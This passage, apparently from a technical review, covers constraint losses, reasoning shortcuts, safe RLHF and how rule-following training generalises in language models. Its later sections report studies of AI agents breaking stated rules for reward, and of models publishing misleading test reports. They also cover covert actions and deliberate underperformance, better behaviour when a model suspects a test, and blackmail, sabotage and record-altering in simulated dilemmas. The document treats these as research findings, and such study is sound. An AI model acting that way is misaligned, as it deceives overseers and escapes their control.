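When several rules apply at once, the layer has to go through the possible combinations of their alternatives, whose number can double with each rule. In artificial stress tests, one prediction took 0.02 seconds with six active rules and 0.92 seconds with ten. A version that treats each rule separately needs less computation but has no guarantee.

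The first task was to control a simulated cooling system under seven rules. In hot weather, for example, either the chiller must run at 45% or more or the fan at 75% or more. The test then shifted to hotter, more humid conditions with heavier workloads, where more rules applied at once. The full version satisfied every rule on both the familiar and the shifted inputs. Networks trained with a penalty often broke the rules, and their errors under the shift were much larger. The full version took about 29 milliseconds per prediction, while the penalty-trained networks took less than a millionth of a second.

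The second task was to identify types of blood cell from their gene activity. The rules came from known links between genes and cell types, and they sometimes contradict each other. No output can satisfy contradictory rules, so in those cases the layer leaves the network's answer unchanged. Pal and Li report that the layer's output satisfied the rules for 100% of the remaining cells. The appendix gives averages of 91% to 95% for training sets of 12 to 234 cells, possibly because those figures include cells with contradictory rules.

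With 12 training cells, the rules raised average accuracy from 25% to 34%, although results varied widely over the three runs. With 234 cells, accuracy was 69% with the rules and 74% without them. Once there were enough examples, the model seems to have learned better from the data alone.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers linear inequalities that must all hold, with coefficients that may depend on the input. Its layer needs no solver. If the proposed output breaks a constraint, the layer calculates candidate outputs on the boundaries of the allowed region, discards any that break another constraint, and chooses the nearest of the rest. A second trained network influences where on a boundary each candidate lies.

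In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. When the network was trained with a penalty for breaking the constraints, the robot hit an obstacle and ended up far from the goal. When it was trained with the CAffNet layer, the robot reached the goal area without breaking any constraints. When the researchers added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle. A correction that keeps every output within the constraints can still spoil the robot's behaviour if the network is trained without it.

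The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of constraints. For 1,000 small optimisation problems, the layer took 1.3 seconds, a network trained with a penalty took about a thousandth of a second, and a conventional solver took 26 seconds. The penalty-trained network broke the equality constraints on every test problem, although its average error on them was only 0.016.

### The case for soft losses

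A constraint loss can handle many rules that these methods can't. An output layer works on one input at a time, so it can't enforce a rule that relates the network's outputs on two different inputs. A penalty can compare those outputs directly. It can also use the network's derivatives, as in physics-informed training, or use another program to check the output. Zhao and colleagues' own comparison of methods lists soft constraints as the only approach that accepts any constraint, though without a guarantee. The penalty also doesn't slow down the trained network.

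Rules with exceptions are another reason to prefer a soft loss to a built-in constraint. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of requiring dogs to have four legs and fish to be in water. Some photographs show a dog whose legs are out of view or a fish on land, and enforcing the rule on those would teach the network something false. With a soft loss, strong evidence in the data can outweigh the rule. The contradictory rules about blood cells show that this problem occurs in practice, as does Gupta and colleagues' finding that more education does not always go with more income.

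However, a loss treats justified exceptions and mistakes the same way. The weight that lets the network classify a fish on land also lets it break the rule where the rule is right. Hoernle and colleagues accept that a guaranteed limit may be harmful in an unforeseen emergency, but argue that experts should still define the limits of a safety-critical system so that they can test it against known worst cases. Their argument is reasonable for a motor's maximum speed, but less so for a rule of thumb about genes.

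### Rules that hold because they never apply

A driving model might be given the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake". No formula can identify a pedestrian directly from pixels, so the developers apply the rule to two of the model's outputs, pedestrian detection and braking. A model that never detects a pedestrian satisfies this rule on every possible image. Formal verification would prove the rule for the whole input space, even though the car would still hit people.

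Training can push a network towards this solution. Suppose the model gives a probability p = 0.3 that there is a pedestrian and a probability b = 0.1 that it should brake. A product loss in the style of DL2 is

p · (1 − b) = 0.27.

Lowering p by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.009, while raising b by 0.01 reduces it by 0.003. Gradient descent therefore pushes three times as hard towards not reporting the pedestrian as towards braking.

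Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when turned upside down. A network can learn to recognise sixes from this rule, but it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a nine.

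Their remedy changes how the loss treats "or". For two alternatives with losses S₁ and S₂, it uses

τ · S₁ + (1 − τ) · S₂,

and training adjusts the weight τ, which lies between 0 and 1, together with the network. In the pedestrian example, a weight of one half would push equally towards both alternatives, however likely the model currently thought each of them. The method also adjusts the balance between the rule and the prediction loss during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed λ.

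The table gives percentages for MNIST, the source of the training images, and for USPS, a different set of handwritten digits used to test the network under a distribution shift. The columns on sixes count only images that really show a six.

| Training | MNIST: digits correct | MNIST: rule holds for sixes | MNIST: sixes recognised | USPS: digits correct | USPS: rule holds for sixes | USPS: sixes recognised |
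|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Adjustable weights | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 98.8 | 75.2 |

With semantic loss, the rule held for 97.0% of the sixes, but the network recognised none of them. On the shifted data, the rule held slightly more often than before, while accuracy on all digits fell from 85.5% to 48.7%. Anyone who tracked only the constraint would have concluded that it generalised. Even the network trained without the rule satisfied it more often on USPS, presumably because it mistook more of the upside-down sixes for something other than a nine.

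Li and colleagues' method learned to recognise sixes and nearly matched the 82.1% accuracy on USPS of a network trained with every label. The method changes which solution training tends to find, but it does not remove the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have settled, the loss for "or" equals the smaller of the two parts, so a network that never answers "nine" to an upside-down six still has a loss of zero.

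It is uncertain how reliably Li and colleagues' method does this. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, July 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the method recognised none of the sixes, compared with 97.7% in the earlier experiment. The difference may arise because Takemura and Inoue trained on 10,000 examples for only five passes, but the method would still be hard to rely on if its results depended so heavily on the training set-up.

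They propose instead to represent the rules as a matrix and give every basic statement, such as "this image is a six", its own truth value. A violated rule raises an extra variable that training tries to keep at zero. They argue that this forces the network to give a definite answer, whereas semantic loss lets it spread its probability over the digits other than nine. Their network recognised 92.3% of the hidden sixes on MNIST and 42.4% on USPS. When they hid the nines instead and reversed the rule, it recognised 65.6% of the nines on MNIST and 19.4% on USPS.

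### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A model can also apply its rules and give correct final answers while attaching the wrong meaning to the intermediate concepts. Marconato and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut. For example, a self-driving car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still stop at the right times. If a new rule then allows it to turn right at a red light, it may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and hit them while turning.

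Takemura and Inoue study a small case called MNIST-Half. The network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Training includes four combinations:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6.

The first two sums determine the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4 if the network answers only with digits from 0 to 4. It can read them correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Each reading gives the right total for every training sum.

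A network that consistently uses one of the wrong readings gets every training sum right but recognises only two of the five digits. When adding any two digits from 0 to 4, it gives the right total for 8 of the 25 ordered pairs, or 32%. It gets 3 + 4 wrong, for example, because it reads the digits as 2 + 3 or 1 + 2, depending on which wrong reading it uses.

The experiment showed the same pattern in the concepts the networks learned. Takemura and Inoue's network recognised 41.1% of the individual digits, and so did NeurASP, which calls a logic solver. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the MNIST test images of the five digits used, so both networks seem to have learned those two and misread the other three.

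Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, since it fixes the meaning of 2 and therefore of 3 and 4. One version of NeurASP then recognised 97.4% of the digits, but Takemura and Inoue's network recognised only 68.3%. Adding 0 + 3 = 3 raised the network's accuracy to 80.1%, and also adding 0 + 4 = 4 raised it to 99.5%. Training therefore does not always find the correct reading, even when the rules allow no other.

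Other systems did much worse, and their results look more like failed training than a reasoning shortcut. Semantic loss reached only 27.1% with all seven sums, and DeepProbLog, which combines networks with probabilistic logic, stayed at 0.2% throughout. All seven sums together allowed only the correct reading, so networks with such low accuracy could not have been adding correctly either.

A network can learn the right concepts without labels when the rules cover enough combinations. Hoernle and colleagues trained MultiplexNet on sets of four images in which the last two showed the sum of the first two. The sets covered all 100 pairs of digits, and the network identified 97.5% of the digits in new images. However, its success depended on the random starting point, and this figure comes from the five best runs, which they selected without labels.

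A model can satisfy the rules and give correct final answers while still using a reasoning shortcut. To detect the shortcut, a developer has to check the concepts against labelled examples, or test the model on combinations where wrong concepts would produce a wrong answer. For MNIST-Half, a few labelled images of the digit 2 would expose both wrong readings.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Zhao and colleagues write that their guarantees for hard constraints "apply only to the specified constraints and their feasibility assumptions". Feasibility means that every input has at least one allowed output. This may not hold when a robot is already moving too fast to avoid a wall. They add that the guarantees do not ensure that the constraints are complete, that the model of the system is accurate, or that conditions in use match those in training and testing.

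The constraints in Zhao and colleagues' robot experiment describe three obstacles at known positions and a simple model of how the robot moves. If the developers had left out a fourth obstacle, the robot could have driven into it without breaking any constraint. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend independent validation, monitoring and an application-specific safety analysis for safety-critical uses.

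## Evidence from language models trained to follow rules

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers want it to follow rules such as "if the user asks for help with a crime, refuse". Such a rule has the usual form of a constraint, but its region is all possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, and no formula identifies the ones that ask for help with a crime.

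Formal verification doesn't cover a rule against harmful responses. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so anyone checking for it must first choose a program, such as a trained classifier, to judge the responses. Existing verifiers also assume that a network always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model draws its response from a probability distribution.

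Their own verifier handles one prompt at a time. It explores possible responses from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities. If the responses explored so far that pass the check have a total probability of 60%, and those that fail have a total of 10%, the probability of passing must lie between 60% and 90%. Repeating this for a random sample of prompts gives a confidence interval for the share of prompts on which the model is risky, but the interval applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from. Experiments on new prompts are needed to test whether a trained rule holds on other kinds of text.

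### Training a model not to contradict itself

The closest match to a constraint loss is the semantic loss that Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) use in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. They ask a model whether a statement is true and treat the probability that it answers "yes" as its degree of belief. The loss then penalises beliefs that break a logical rule.

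One rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.6. The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45. Training could lower this loss by reducing the probability of the first statement. The version of the loss for larger models therefore also requires the first statement to match its known truth value, which raises the loss to −log(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.62.

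The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, most of them animals. The table shows the test results for a model with 770 million parameters. Consistency is the share of if-then rules the model satisfied, counting only rules whose "if" statement it labelled true. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model labels most true statements, and few false ones, as true.

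| Method | Consistency | F1 score on facts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Logic solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Training on facts alone | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Training with the logic loss | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The rules carried over to new entities almost perfectly. Training on facts alone did badly because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to reject nearly everything. When training on facts alone had access to 75% of a larger set of facts, it matched training with the logic loss at 0.98 for consistency, so the logic loss helped most when facts were scarce. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that the transfer depended on the similarity between the training and test entities. If a model's pretraining text covered both albatrosses and penguins, it may need little further training to connect them.

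Generalising to new types of rule was harder. In a second experiment, Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on one type of rule and tested on others. Under "implication", the model accepts B if A implies B and A is true. Under "reverse implication", it also reasons from "not B" to "not A". Under "negation", it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

| Rules in training | F1 score on facts | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation |
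|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| All of these except reverse implication | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

After training on implication, the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, far more often than before training. It scored 0.98 on implications but only 0.52 on their reverse, although the two are logically equivalent. The model had evidently learned to answer one form of question, not the logic behind it. Training on both rules together lowered its scores on implication but greatly improved them on everything involving negation.

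The score of 0.48 for training on negation is an average over four pairs of answer words, and the results varied widely between pairs. The model satisfied the negation rule in 92% of cases when it had to answer "true" or "false" and in 100% when it had to answer "yes" or "no", but in only 1% with "correct" or "incorrect" and in none with "right" or "wrong". Training had used two of these formats, presumably the first two. Changing the answer words was therefore enough to make the model break the rule, even though the question meant the same thing. After training on the combined rules, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on all four pairs.

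Another dataset, EntailmentBank, contains chains of scientific statements, such as that ice melts and that melting doesn't change mass. The model trained on implication scored 0.98 there, however long the chain, but this doesn't show that it learned any logic. Every statement in the test is true, so a model that always says "yes" can't break an implication. Asked to answer "yes" or "no", the model said "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and never said "no"; its other 78 answers were invalid.

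Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on properties of six categories, such as dogs and boats, and got mixed results when they tested it on 432 narrower ones. The F1 score on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and the implication score rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but the reverse implication score fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

### Limits on average harm

Most rules for language models concern behaviour that no logical formula describes. Developers often teach it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to earn a higher predicted reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed, adds a cost model that learns from separate judgements of harmfulness. The training problem becomes:

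maximise the average reward, subject to: average cost c(x, y) ≤ d,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response and d is a limit that the developer chooses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how a weight on the cost changes during training, as in the dual method. The limit applies to the average over prompts from the training distribution, not to each response.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and HC-RLHF, which uses the Seldonian approach to limit the cost with high confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which introduces HC-RLHF, measures harm on its test set with the trained cost model, so the confidence applies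 to that model's scores. If the cost model misjudges an unfamiliar kind of request, a low average cost does not prevent harmful responses to it.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) address the problem of limiting only the average loss of safety. They study fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task and can weaken its safe behaviour. For each safety example, they measure how much the log probability of a safe answer has dropped. Suppose the average drop may be at most 0.1. If the drop is 1.8 on 5% of the examples and zero on the rest, the average is 0.09 and the model meets the limit, even though the safe answer has become about one-sixth as likely on that 5%.

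They limit the share of bad cases instead, and allow at most 5% of the examples to drop by more than 0.1. Counting cases gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they replace the count with

max(0, 1 + 10 · (drop − 0.1)).

This measure is 0 for an example that hasn't changed, 1 at the threshold and 2 for a drop of 0.2. Each example beyond the threshold adds at least 1 to the total, so if the average is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of the examples can be beyond the threshold. During training, the program only estimates this average from small batches, so sampling errors can let violations through.

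Entesari and Fazlyab report that the method consistently beat earlier defences on three models, even when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. They enforced the limit on 5,000 examples from the public BeaverTails collection and tested on 700 harmful prompts held out from the same collection, so the test prompts were new but of a familiar kind. The 5% that the limit permits could also all concern one subject, and that subject might be much more common when the model is in use.

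### Penalties for breaking stated rules

Experiments on agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, have tested a penalty on tasks of a different kind. Shen's *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) built simulated workplaces in which an agent could earn a higher reward by breaking a rule than by any honest strategy. In one, the agent could finish more work by calling an outside service more often than it was allowed to. The instructions stated each rule, and a program checked the record of the agent's actions.

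The penalty subtracted 1 from the reward if the agent had broken any rule at any time. Unlike training with a constraint loss, reinforcement learning needs no gradient of the penalty. On new examples of the outside-service task, the original 4-billion-parameter model finished the work without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training for reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%.

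Shen then tested the agents trained on resource limits on a different task, publishing a product whose approval rules could change along the way. An agent might obtain a valid test report and then learn that the rules now required a new one. Agents trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on reward alone. In a harder version, where the approval itself created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. Training on reward alone had rewarded violations, so part of each gap may exist because that training made agents worse at following rules.

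The penalty's effect transferred less well from honest reporting to resource limits. An agent trained with the penalty on a software-repair task, where it could raise its score by publishing misleading test reports, broke no rule in 48 attempts at that task. When the same agent had to allocate limited resources, in 27.4% of attempts it committed violations that scored higher than any honest strategy, compared with 45.2% without the penalty. The absence of violations on the training task is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, with 95% confidence, which is still far below 27.4%.

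### Training against covert actions

Some developers train models directly on written rules. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI studied this approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers do not want.

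Deliberative alignment teaches a model to recall written principles and reason about them before it acts. It raises the same question about generalisation as constraint losses do, although it isn't strictly a constraint loss, because no formula measures how far a response is from obeying the principles.

Apollo and OpenAI tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training tasks and included more than 180 simulated environments. Training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. This was much better than the transfer between Shen's tasks, but the training generalised only partly to models that already had misaligned goals.

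The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Apollo and OpenAI found that reasoning that it was a test made the models take fewer covert actions, and reasoning that it was real made them take more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of testing explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and never acts covertly in those. If its overall rate of covert action is 0.4%, its rate in the tests it mistakes for real use is 4%. Most situations that actual users supply are also ones the model takes for real use. The shift from testing to use is hard to sample, because any input that developers invent for a test may contain signs that it is one.

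### The same rule in new settings

Other recent results support broad generalisation. *ACTR* (2026) trained reasoning models to respond safely in several languages and tested them in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, none of which appeared in that training data. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell in these languages too. Presumably the models had already learned from ordinary text that a request means the same in Swahili as in English, so they had less to learn from the safety training.

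Agents can also carry safe behaviour from one set of tools to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) developed a defence against harmful tasks spread over several steps, using 55 tasks in a file system, and tested it on eight other kinds of software, including a database and a shopping site. Without a defence, 41.0% to 63.4% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, 0.0% to 6.8% did, close to the result on the file system.

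Training that closely resembles the test can be less useful than training that looks quite different. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well, but its misbehaviour rate on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

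Training on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on the largest set of imitation dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models not trained on them. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated how well the rule generalised.

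Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act. When they added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the training tasks did not require tools. Like Monteiro and colleagues' mixtures of data and random points, this spreads the training over more of the input space, but the benefit was small.

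The researchers caution that a 0% rate on their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation. A later study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog looked for failures in new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript.

### Rules that training never demonstrates

A harder test is whether a model follows a rule that it has read about but that its fine-tuning examples never demonstrate. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter of seven rules. They first midtrained the model, which means they continued its initial training on selected documents, in this case 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules.

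The models fully learned the five rules they had practised, even without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Even then, the models followed these two rules far less reliably than the five they had practised. Some of the midtraining documents contained examples of the two rules in action, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions.

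A few contradictory examples could undo the effect. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example was consistent with both following the charter and maximising profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. Both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

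Models fine-tuned on identical demonstrations can learn different values. In a study of midtraining, Anthropic taught models different written specifications and then fine-tuned them on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed the values in its own specification on subjects such as art, transport and politics. The examples did not determine what the models would do elsewhere, just as functions can agree at every penalty point and differ between those points.

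Developers can also supply the relevant rule in the prompt. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a safety classifier after removing a tenth of the safety rules and all their examples. On cases covered by the missing rules, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.61 without the relevant rule in the prompt and 0.75 with it. The classifier could make some use of a rule left out of its safety training, but someone had to identify the relevant rule first.
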